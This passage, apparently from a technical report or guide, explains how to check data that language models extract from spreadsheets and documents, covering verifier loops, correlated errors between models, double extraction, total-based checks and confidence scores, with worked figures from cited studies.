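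AI systems still struggle with harder spreadsheets. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks, with an average of 11.8 sheets per file. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 34.89% of them. In the debugging tasks, where a model has to find and repair errors without being told where they are, it corrected about half of the affected cells on average but got only 12% of the tasks entirely right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* attributes most failures to inspecting too little of the spreadsheet or choosing the wrong cells to change. By September, the WPS agent led this benchmark too, with 50.86%, according to 张 (2026), in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*.

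The experiments with SpreadsheetAgent therefore used models much weaker than the current best. A stronger extractor would probably leave fewer errors for the verifiers to find, although the files in the newer benchmark also provide more opportunities for error.

### How much each part added

Ren and colleagues ran an *ablation*, removing parts of the system to see how much each one mattered. The solver was Qwen3-30B throughout. The question counts below are calculated from the published hard scores. For example, 18.42% of 912 questions is 168.

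| Version | Soft score (%) | Gain | Questions right on the hard score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 16.41 | | 117 | |
| With a sketch | 20.18 | 3.77 | 146 | 29 |
| With a sketch and the extractor's tools | 21.45 | 1.27 | 160 | 14 |
| With verification as well | 22.37 | 0.92 | 168 | 8 |

Verification produced about 15% of the total improvement in the soft score. Ren and colleagues write that it "plays a critical role", because removing it lowered every score they measured. That reading is generous, since most of the improvement came before any verifier checked the sketch, and a difference of eight questions could be due to chance.

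Correct answers rose from 72 to 78 on sheet-level tasks, but only from 88 to 90 on cell-level tasks. Perhaps changing a whole sheet depends more on knowing exactly where each table begins and ends, which is the sort of thing the verifiers check.

Ren and colleagues may have underestimated what verification can do because they measured it last, after the tools had already helped the extractor avoid some errors. They also conclude that tools and verification reinforce each other, but to show this they would need to test a version with verification and without the tools, which they did not do. Such a version would be hard to build because the verifiers use the same kinds of tools to look at the sheet.

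Looking carefully the first time seems to have helped at least as much as checking afterwards. In the version without verification, the solver got 12 fewer questions right without the LaTeX tool and six fewer without the image tool. The format of the sketch mattered less. Without the tools or verification, the solver got 146 questions right with a YAML sketch, 149 with JSON and 141 with free-form text, all well above the 117 it got with no sketch.

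The experiment doesn't show why verification added so little, because the researchers scored only the solver's final answers, not the accuracy of the sketches. The verifiers' false acceptance and false rejection rates are therefore unknown. The first drafts may have been mostly right, leaving little to correct. The verifiers may have missed the errors, or the extractor may have failed to fix the ones they found. Qwen3-30B may also have been too weak to benefit from a better sketch.

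These explanations call for different remedies. To help tell them apart, one could measure the maximum gain using correct sketches made by people, and count the errors in the sketches before and after the loop. If the maximum gain were large but the loop left most errors in place, the verifiers or the corrections would be at fault.

### A stronger extractor

In the ablation, a large model wrote the sketches for a much smaller one. Ren and colleagues also tried weaker extractors. The table gives the hard score for Qwen3-30B and the soft score for GPT-OSS-20B, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

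| Extractor | Qwen3-30B as solver, hard score (%) | GPT-OSS-20B as solver, soft score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.83 | 25.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.82 | 25.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.79 | 27.85 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 18.42 | 32.16 |

The second column uses the soft score because one of the hard scores for GPT-OSS-20B must be wrong. The paper reports that, with sketches from Qwen3-Coder-480B, GPT-OSS-20B scores 27.81% on cell-level tasks, 25.64% on sheet-level tasks and 29.25% overall. An overall score can't be higher than both of its parts, and these two imply about 27%.

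Qwen3-30B got only nine more questions right with its own sketches than with no sketch, but 51 more with sketches from the larger model. GPT-OSS-20B gained almost nothing from the sketches of the weaker Qwen3-30B, and Ren and colleagues suggest that it mostly ignored them and relied on its own reading of the sheet. Qwen3-Coder-480B gained 11 points from its own sketches, so working out the layout before starting the task seems to help a strong model too.

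These results suggest that someone with a limited budget would do better to improve the extractor before adding verifiers. Replacing Qwen3-30B with Qwen3-Coder-480B as extractor raised the number of correct answers by 42, compared with eight for verification. Weaker checking may account for some of the difference, though, because Ren and colleagues kept GLM-4.5V for the images but don't say whether the LaTeX verifier changed along with the extractor.

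### Tables with nested headers

Ren and colleagues also tested the system on RealHiTBench, a set of questions about Excel tables with several levels of headers. The models received each Excel table as a file and explored it with Python. The results table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer, first without SpreadsheetAgent and then with it.

| Solver | Checking facts | Numerical reasoning | Understanding structure |
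|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 → 46.2 | 28.7 → 35.8 | 37.9 → 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.8 → 48.7 | 34.6 → 44.6 | 33.8 → 39.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 → 64.1 | 55.4 → 58.2 | 54.0 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66.5 → 69.1 | 54.6 → 55.3 | 73.0 → 76.3 |

Every score rose, but the benefit was less reliable when the researchers gave other models the whole table as LaTeX text. The small Llama 3.1-8B improved from 10.4% to 15.7% on numerical reasoning. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B gained less than a point on the same task and fell from 73.5% to 70.7% on questions about structure. A sketch is probably most useful when the solver can't process the whole table, as with the long spreadsheets SpreadsheetAgent is meant for. The researchers didn't repeat these tests without verification, so the gains can only be credited to the system as a whole.

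### What the loop costs

The first stage takes an average of 97 seconds and 19.54 agent calls per spreadsheet, on a server with eight Nvidia H800 processors. Handling 912 spreadsheets one after another would take about 25 hours. The stage runs only once per file, so the time is easier to justify for a company that asks many questions about the same file than for someone with a single question. Ren and colleagues don't report extraction and verification times separately, so it is unknown how much time those eight extra questions add.

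The number of calls also makes it unclear how often the loop finished properly. The researchers allowed at most 20 rounds of tool calls. If their "agent calls" are the same as these rounds, at least 54% of the spreadsheets must have used all 20 for the average to reach 19.54. Many sketches might then have reached the limit without both verifiers passing them, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

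## Choosing a second model that makes different mistakes

SpreadsheetAgent uses the same models to extract and to check, so a verifier may repeat the extractor's mistake and approve it. Using a verifier from another company often helps, but the benefit is limited because models from different companies get many of the same things wrong.

Two models have *correlated errors* when they get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance. Suppose an extractor gets 60 of 1,200 fields wrong, and a second model that reads the same sheets also gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, the second model will misread only about three of the extractor's 60 wrong fields. It has the right value for the other 57, so it could expose nearly all of the extractor's errors. If the models both get 40 of the same fields wrong, the second model has the right value for only 20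 of the extractor's 60. The second model is 95% accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it will be as a check.

Two models sometimes make the same error because the source is hard to read, since a smudge can cause any model to misread the text. Other shared errors probably occur because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Choosing a different model may help with errors caused by similar training, but not with those caused by a hard-to-read source.

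### Checking across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared verifiers on nine benchmarks, using 37 models from seven families. A family is a series of related models, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. In each test, one model attempted a problem. A verifier then received the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing, and judged whether the answer was correct. The verifier was the same model, another model from its family, or a model from a different family.

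The researchers scored each pairing by its *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the solver gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, an accuracy of 0.80, and the verifier has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 50%. The verifier then accepts 720 of the 800 right answers and 100 of the 200 wrong ones. Precision is 720 ÷ 820, or 0.88, a gain of 0.08 over the solver's accuracy. Halving the false rejection rate would leave the gain at about 0.08, but halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 0.14.

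Anyone using this measure also needs to know how many answers the verifier accepts. In the example, the verifier rejects 180 answers, 80 of which are correct. A verifier that accepted only the ten easiest answers could reach perfect precision and a gain of 0.20, but someone would still have to deal with the other 990.

Lu and colleagues designed the measure for systems in which the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In these systems, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision as the number of attempts grows. They tested 144 pairings with up to ten attempts, and the calculated gain predicted the actual improvement well. Retrying may help less in extraction, because an extractor that reads a smudged 60 as 80 may do so every time. For extracted data, it is safer to treat the gain as a measure of how much more reliable the accepted fields are than the record as a whole.

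Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different family than the solver, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved problems more accurately tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's, even if the two models came from different families.

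Strong models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

These experiments used reasoning tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, but none involved extracting data from a document. Verification helped most with mathematics and logic, and least with questions that depend on knowledge, where the verifier needs to know much the same things as the solver. Extraction has elements of both. Adding up a row to test an amount resembles checking a sum, but reading a blurred figure takes the same skill whichever model does it. It is reasonable to expect a verifier from another family to do better on extraction too, but these experiments don't show how much better.

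### Stronger models and harder errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

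Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

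Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. That model accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers wherever its own were wrong. A program that compares two extractions has the same weakness. But a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while an amount field could hold almost any number, so two extractors will rarely produce the same wrong amount by chance. When their wrong amounts do match, the errors probably have a common cause, such as a struck-out 80 that is still legible.

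Improving the extractor can also make its errors harder for the verifier to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge each other's solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which may account for part of the difference, but nearly every verifier missed a larger share of the errors when the solver was stronger.

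The researchers' explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to notice, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason correctly from it. Similarly, checking the sales sheet's figures against the printed totals would reveal a single wrong digit but not swapped quarter labels.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one extractor gets 80% of fields right and another gets 95% right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right values from either. If the verifier accepts 32% of the first extractor's errors, 92% of the values it accepts are right, a gain of 12 percentage points. If it accepts 83% of the second extractor's errors, the gain is less than 1 point. The second extractor is still more accurate without a verifier (95%) than the first is with one (92%).

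A better verifier may not restore the gain. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the solver became stronger, and also on very easy and very hard problems. Neither verifier helped much in any of these cases.

### Why extra verifiers add little

If one verifier misses too much, a builder might add several more and take a vote. Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated votes contain. With n verifiers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ between each pair, the *effective number* is

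n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n correlated votes has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, and the average of m independent votes has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so correlated verifiers can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many are added.

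| Correlation (ρ) | 2 verifiers | 3 verifiers | 9 verifiers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

Real models fall well within this range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation on 1,000 items was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18 and a ceiling of about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli counted an answer as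 wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the "errors" are matters of judgement.

More recent models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

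This seems to contradict the advantage Lu and colleagues found for verifiers from other families, but both results can be true because the experiments differ. Lu and colleagues tested whether a verifier accepts another model's wrong answer, and they used earlier models. Hossain and colleagues tested whether two judges make the same mistake on the same item. Someone pairing two of the strongest recent models still shouldn't assume that models from different companies will make different errors.

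Weaker models were more independent. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But this didn't always improve the vote. The mixed group was right on 91.5% of items, while GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

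The effective number describes the information in an average vote. It doesn't predict a majority's accuracy or show why errors coincide. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) applied the formula to a single checking program that graded eight answers to the same mathematics problem. The correlation was 0.53 and the effective number was 1.70, but Xin points out that differences in difficulty between problems could produce some of this correlation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on the first dataset.

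### Comparing two independent extractions

A second model can extract the same fields from the source, instead of giving a verdict on the first model's output, and a program can compare the results. The fields that differ then go to a person or a further step. This is the AI version of double data entry. Neither model receives the other's values, so the first reading can't influence the second, and the comparison can also find a value that only one model left out.

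In an early test of this method, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus each extracted data from 17 publications on prostate cancer trials, giving 391 pairs of answers. The models agreed on 342 pairs (87%), and those answers were 94% accurate. Each model by itself was about 90% accurate. On the 49 pairs where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was 41% accurate and Claude was 50% accurate, so disagreement was a useful sign of error.

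The researchers then showed each model the other's answer, along with the original text or image, and asked it to check. This "cross-critique" resolved 25 of the 49 disagreements. The answers the models now agreed on had an accuracy of 0.76, so agreement after cross-critique is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. A program that treats both kinds of agreement the same would accept roughly six wrong answers from the cross-critique, in addition to about 20 wrong answers that the models had agreed on from the start. On the 24 answers still in dispute, accuracy was only 0.18 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.45 for Claude, so a person would have to check those against the source.

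### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields

Vivekanantha and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models on eight papers about repeat knee surgery in young patients. Each paper had 48 fields, for a total of 384. An orthopaedic resident compared every value with a human-prepared reference and graded it correct, partially correct or incorrect. The study reports nine combinations of the two models' grades, which reduce to the following four.

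| | Gemini fully correct | Gemini not fully correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 fully correct | 315 | 13 | 328 |
| GPT-5.2 not fully correct | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Total | 326 | 58 | 384 |

GPT-5.2 was less than fully correct on 56 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 58. If their errors were independent, they would share about 8 (56 × 58 ÷ 384), but they shared 45. The correlation between their errors is 0.75, so the two models are equivalent to about 1.14 independent ones. If GPT-5.2 were the extractor, Gemini would have a fully correct value for only 11 of GPT-5.2's 56 faulty fields.

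The paper's headline result is much more favourable, with at least one model fully correct on 365 fields, or 95.1%. But its own table gives 339, or 88.3%, because both models fell short on the other 45. Its counts for six groups of fields also add up to 339. Only one of the eight papers had a rate above 95.1%, so that figure can't be the average. The lower figure is almost certainly right, which means neither model had a complete answer for 11.7% of fields, not 4.9%.

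Most of the shared errors were less serious than a wrong number. Both models were partially correct on 28 of the 45 fields, often because they gave an average but left out the range around it. Vivekanantha and colleagues say such gaps wouldn't change the overall interpretation. The gaps would still matter to someone combining results statistically, which requires measures of spread. Both models were incorrect on another 15 fields. Errors in the sections on surgery often came from assigning a technique from the first operation to the repeat operation, or the reverse.

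A program that flagged only disagreements could miss most of the 45 shared errors, although the number depends on how often the two models gave matching answers. If both answers were partially correct but left out different details, a comparison would flag the field. The paper appears to count the 28 partially correct pairs as agreement, but it doesn't print the answers. The sample is also small, and one of the eight papers accounts for 13 of the shared errors.

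### How far to trust agreement

The value of agreement depends heavily on the field. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, used GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonar Pro to extract 22 variables from 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four models gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items, or 45.6%. Of those answers, 14.2% didn't match the experts' reference exactly, and 4.7% were still wrong after reviewers allowed for differences in wording.

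Before they began, the researchers sorted the variables by how much interpretation each required. The table gives the share of unanimous answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Type of variable | Unanimous answers | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| Complex | 21 | 38.1% |

The last figure is based on only 21 answers, and all three would be higher with an allowance for wording. Still, the pattern suggests accepting agreement automatically only for simple fields. In this dataset, that rule would have accepted about a quarter of the items, with an error rate of 3.4%.

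Disagreement was often less serious than it looked. The four models gave four different answers on 345 items, but for 96.2% of these items at least one answer meant the same as the reference. A comparison program therefore needs a rule for when two values count as the same, or it will send people many differences in wording to review, such as "MRI" and "magnetic resonance imaging". The researchers also excluded eight items for which every model returned "not reported", so the experiment can't show how often all four missed a value that was there.

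Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for using a second model. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), which extracts details of police stops and other facts from judgments, found that repeated runs of GPT-5.6-terra generally agreed with each other more than with other models or with the human reference. High agreement between runs mainly shows that a model is consistent. A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether it is correct. In a small exploratory test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 12 that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both answered wrongly in the same way, with high confidence.

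### Errors that agreement hides

Two extractions can agree on a wrong value for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason for the shared error | Example on the sales sheet | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier step damaged the text | Both models receive "80 60" without the strikethrough | Giving one model the original image |
| The instructions are unclear | The schema doesn't say whether amounts are in euros or thousands | A clearer description of the field |
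| Both models expect something more familiar | Both correct an unusual product name to an ordinary word | A conventional OCR program |
| The source itself is wrong | Someone typed 200 instead of 220 | Another document, or a person who knows |

Damaged text is easy to overlook as a source of shared errors because two entirely different models may still depend on the same OCR program. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that two of its biochemistry papers were available only as images, and that OCR corrupted their exponents. If 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁸ before extraction starts, every model that works from the text will probably report the same wrong quantity. Agreement was also useful in this study, because when almost all the models departed from the reference data, the error turned out to be in the reference.

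Unclear instructions can cause genuine disagreement between models, and can also make their agreement misleading. In the court judgments, one field recorded why the police had stopped a driver. For erratic driving, the choices included "suspected intoxication" and "traffic violation", and human annotators disagreed about which to use, as did the models. A better extractor wouldn't settle this, because the field's definition doesn't specify which choice is right. Even if two models made the same choice, their agreement would be weak evidence of what the schema's designers had meant.

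Models that read images also tend to replace odd text with more likely text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports that a vision-language model shown the typo "prbolem" often returns "problem", whereas conventional OCR transcribes the letters as printed. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how the surroundings affect this by generating 781 images in which a sign or label carried a misspelled word and the scene suggested the normal one. The 15 models they tested, from seven families, returned the normal spelling on between 8% and 59% of the images. The text was clear, and the prompt asked only for the words inside a red outline.

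The rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 29.6% to 11.0% when everything outside the outline was greyed out. Cheng and colleagues built these images to provoke mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary documents, but they suggest a risk for surnames, part numbers and other text that resembles a more common word. For such fields, an OCR program that reads one character at a time may be a more useful second reader than another large model, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

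Two models that carefully read a misleading document may well draw the same wrong conclusion. A heading may describe the wrong period, an outdated price list may look current, or a chart may exaggerate a trend. A third reading will probably only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If someone typed 200 for desks where the true figure was 220, a record that contains 200 matches the source, so checking it against the source gives no reason to flag it.

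### Accuracy or independence

A less accurate second model can be the better choice if it shares fewer errors with the extractor. Suppose the extractor gets 60 of 1,200 fields wrong, and a company is considering two models for a second extraction. Candidate A makes fewer errors than Candidate B but shares more errors with the extractor. For simplicity, assume that when two models get the same field wrong, they give the same wrong value.

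| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Fields it gets wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Errors it shares with the extractor | 30 | 15 |
| Extractor errors that the comparison flags | 30 | 45 |
| Correct extractor values that it flags | 10 | 75 |
| Total fields to review | 40 | 120 |

Candidate B leaves half as many errors undetected, but reviewers have to check three times as many fields. It is the better choice if a missed error is expensive, for example when the amounts go straight into a payment system. Candidate A may be better if reviewers have little time and the downstream task can tolerate a few wrong values.

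Filling in this table requires a sample of fields whose correct values people have already established. For groups of judges, Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each model's accuracy and the mistakes the models share. The sample must be large enough to contain a reasonable number of errors. If the extractor is wrong on 5% of fields, a sample of 100 will include only about five errors, too few to distinguish the two candidates, while a sample of 1,000 will include about 50.

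## Choosing which regions to inspect again

A verifier that rechecks the whole source does about as much work as a second extractor, and it may change some right values to wrong ones. *Selective re-inspection*, or rechecking only chosen regions, limits both the work and the risk. The choice of regions depends on how likely an error is in each one and how much damage it would do. Ren and colleagues left this choice to their verifiers' judgement, but ordinary code can find many of the likely errors first, with almost no computation.

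### Checks that code can make

The table shows what five simple checks would catch and miss on the sales sheet.

| Check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The text "80 60" in a field that requires a number | 80,000 for chairs, Q2, online |
| Unit and range | 120 euros for desks, if the program knows that sales run to tens of thousands | 260,000 for desks instead of 200,000 |
| Date | A quarter labelled Q5 | Q1 and Q2 swapped |
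| Quoted text | The invented 50 for lamps, which isn't on the sheet | The 80 for chairs, which is on the sheet but struck out |
| Totals | The 260 for desks and the 80 for chairs | Q1 and Q2 swapped throughout, totals included |

For the quoted-text check, the program has to divide the record's value by 1,000 before it searches, because the record stores euros and the sheet gives thousands of euros. It also has to match whole numbers, because the digits "50" occur inside 150 and 250.

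*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example in which an invoice dated February 12, 2024, for $1,530.00 became a record with the date 2024-02-31 and the amount 1530.50. A date check would have caught the first error because that date doesn't exist, and a quoted-text check would have caught the second because that amount doesn't appear in the invoice. For scientific data, a program can also test whether a value is physically possible. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts data on solar cells from published papers, flags quantities whose units don't fit the field, and removes cells whose efficiency exceeds the theoretical limit.

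Piccioli and colleagues measured how well a program that checks quoted text works on Italian tax judgments. Of 264 legal references that their model extracted from 50 judgments, experts found 31 that it had made up or wrongly listed as legal principles. The program removed 29 of these, along with 7 of the 233 valid references, and the share of bad references fell from 11.7% to 0.9%. Because a plain text search would have rejected many valid references that the model had worded differently, the program also compares standard identifiers and accepts a reference if its number appears in the judgment near the right year. The two bad references it missed had a number and year that appeared in the judgment but named the wrong court.

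A program that reads only the record can miss serious errors. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) covers the tables in clinical trial protocols that show which procedures take place at which visit. If the extractor shifts the columns by one, every mark lands on the wrong visit, but the program that checks the table's structure finds no error. The extractor's instructions therefore include counting the columns on the page and comparing their names, from left to right, with the names it extracted.

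### How totals locate an error

Suppose the extractor records 260 for desks sold in shops in Q1, where the sheet has 200. The desks row then adds up to 700 instead of the printed 640, and the Q1 shops column adds up to 480 instead of 420. Every other total still matches. The row and column share only one cell, so a program can send the verifier to that cell. Both sums are 60 too high, which also suggests a single error.

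The size of the difference can help explain the error. Zhou and Snyder (2026) worked this out in *TableVision* for a system that extracts old American election returns. If the only error is one misread digit, the difference has a single non-zero digit, as 60 does. If the extractor has swapped two digits, the difference is a multiple of nine. For example, reading 140 as 410 adds 270.

An omitted row leaves a different pattern, in which each column falls short by the amount in that row. Without the lamps row, the four columns of the sales record fall short by 40, 70, 30 and 0. Zhou and Snyder found a real case in an Iowa register from 1894, where three columns for Delaware County were short by 38, 3 and 71 votes. The page had a row for Union township with those numbers, but the extractor had treated it as a heading.

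Two errors in the same row can cancel out. If the extractor also records 120 instead of 180 for desks sold in shops in Q2, the desks row adds up to 640 again. The column totals still reveal the errors, because one column is now 60 too high and another is 60 too low. Errors can pass both the row and column checks only if at least four cells are wrong by amounts that balance, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Neither check catches swapped labels, because the numbers still add up to their totals.

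### Totals in a state budget

In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used totals to check extraction from a much larger source, the 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka. Its seven volumes have 1,054 pages, and some tables continue for many pages. The budget divides spending into several levels, with a total at each. After Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the tables, a program checked whether the lowest-level items added up to the total above them. It also compared totals that appear in two tables. The figures below combine all seven volumes.

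| Check | Number of checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Items add up to the printed total | 1,634 | 1,304 (79.8%) |
| The same total matches in two tables | 677 | 648 (95.7%) |
| Both | 2,311 | 1,952 (84.5%) |

The sums probably failed more often because one wrong item is enough to make a sum fail. For each failure, the program reports the page, the heading and the columns that don't match. One entry in the paper is for a total on page 3, where two of the four columns failed. A reviewer can go straight to those two columns instead of searching the 227-page volume.

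Aggarwal and colleagues had no correct version of the budget to compare with, so their pass rate doesn't measure accuracy. One wrong value can make a check fail even if the other values it covers are right, and errors that cancel out can go undetected. Some failures may come from mistakes in the budget itself. The researchers suggest reviewing or re-extracting the failed parts, but don't report how many errors this would fix.

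### When the source's own totals are wrong

Suppose the sales sheet gave the total for chairs as 470. The chairs row would fail its check but no column would, which suggests that the printed total is wrong and the cells are right. A program that changed one of the cells to make the row add up to 470 would replace a faithful value with an invented one. The program should instead keep the numbers as printed and note that they don't add up.

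Zhou and Snyder follow this policy. They tested their system on 2,201 columns from five Wisconsin volumes, each column giving one candidate's votes in one county. In 2,042 columns the votes added up to the printed total. In another 118 they didn't, but a second reading confirmed every cell, so the researchers kept the numbers but flagged them. They withheld the remaining 41. Official returns were available for 934 of the columns that added up, and agreed with 933 of them.

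Official returns also covered 35 of the flagged columns. In all 35, the printed total was correct, so the mistake was somewhere in the rows. A program that changed the total to match the rows would have replaced 35 correct numbers with wrong ones. This result is consistent with the odds. A column with 24 rows and a total contains 25 numbers, and if each is equally likely to be wrong, the total will be the wrong one only 1 time in 25.

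Using a total to fill in a cell that nobody can read is also risky. In one Iowa county, the 75 readable cells in a column came to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so the missing number appeared to be 267. But any mistake in reading the other 75 cells would change that figure. Zhou and Snyder calculate that filling cells this way nearly doubles the error rate compared with unchecked readings, and they left the cell empty. A total is safer for choosing between two actual readings, as with the smudged figure for chairs.

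Totals are less useful when they cover many cells. In the general-election volumes, none of the 72 columns with 15 rows or fewer failed the check, compared with 58% of the 24 Milwaukee County columns, which have hundreds of rows. At those volumes' error rate of about 1.1 per 1,000 cells, Zhou and Snyder put the best length for a column with a single total at about 31 rows. A program should therefore use subtotals wherever the source includes them.

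A matching total is also weak evidence if the extraction is very poor. Zhou and Snyder tried several open-source OCR tools with various settings on three badly scanned pages. The tools produced 23 columns that passed the check, and all 23 were wrong. In 16 of them, the number the program treated as the total wasn't the printed total.

### How well confidence predicts errors

Many fields have no total to check against, so the extractor's confidence is an obvious signal to try. A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, and some companies let customers see these probabilities. One can also ask the model how sure it is, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer.

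Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, compared these signals on invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, an older model that got 26.6% of them wrong. The table gives each signal's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Signal | Trained on fields with known answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
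| Confidence stated by the model | No | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | No | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | No | 0.744 |
| Token probability statistics | Yes | 0.880 |
| OCR measurements | Yes | 0.896 |
| All signals together | Yes | 0.928 |

The untrained signals are too weak to rely on. Training a classifier on 1,072 fields made the token probabilities much more useful, and adding disagreement with a second extraction raised the full system from 0.911 to 0.928. Kumar concludes from the OCR result that extraction errors come from the document, not the model. The evidence is thin because the gap between 0.896 and 0.880 rests on only 267 test fields. The two most influential OCR measurements also record how closely the extracted value resembles text that the OCR program found, so they are partly a quoted-text check and partly a measure of the page's legibility.

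The paper also reports that the system can accept 80% of the fields with 99.1% accuracy. That is impossible, because the system extracted only 73.3% of the fields correctly, so even a perfect ranking would be 91.6% accurate over the top 80%. The 99.1% may apply to a smaller group of fields with the highest scores.

To decide whether a field is worth inspecting, a company needs an accurate probability of error as well as a good ranking. Kumar's full system gave probabilities that were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Calibration, which adjusts the scores to match error rates on fields with known answers, reduced this to about 3 points. On receipts, which the system hadn't trained on, the AUC fell to 0.858, so a company should recalibrate for its own documents.

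Some newer models don't reveal their token probabilities. When Goh and Mueller tested five models on four datasets, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro provided them. The other models' probabilities varied widely in how well they predicted errors. The alternative is to have a second model score each field. Goh and Mueller used the inexpensive GPT-4.1-mini, and found that asking about each field separately worked better than asking about all of them at once. Their own method, developed by their employer, Cleanlab, combines five different requests per document and did better still.

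Field scores are useful because each document usually has few errors. In one of these datasets, which covers 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right, which works out to about two wrong fields per faulty document. Someone rechecking every field in a faulty document would read about 54 correct values to find them.

### Layout and image quality

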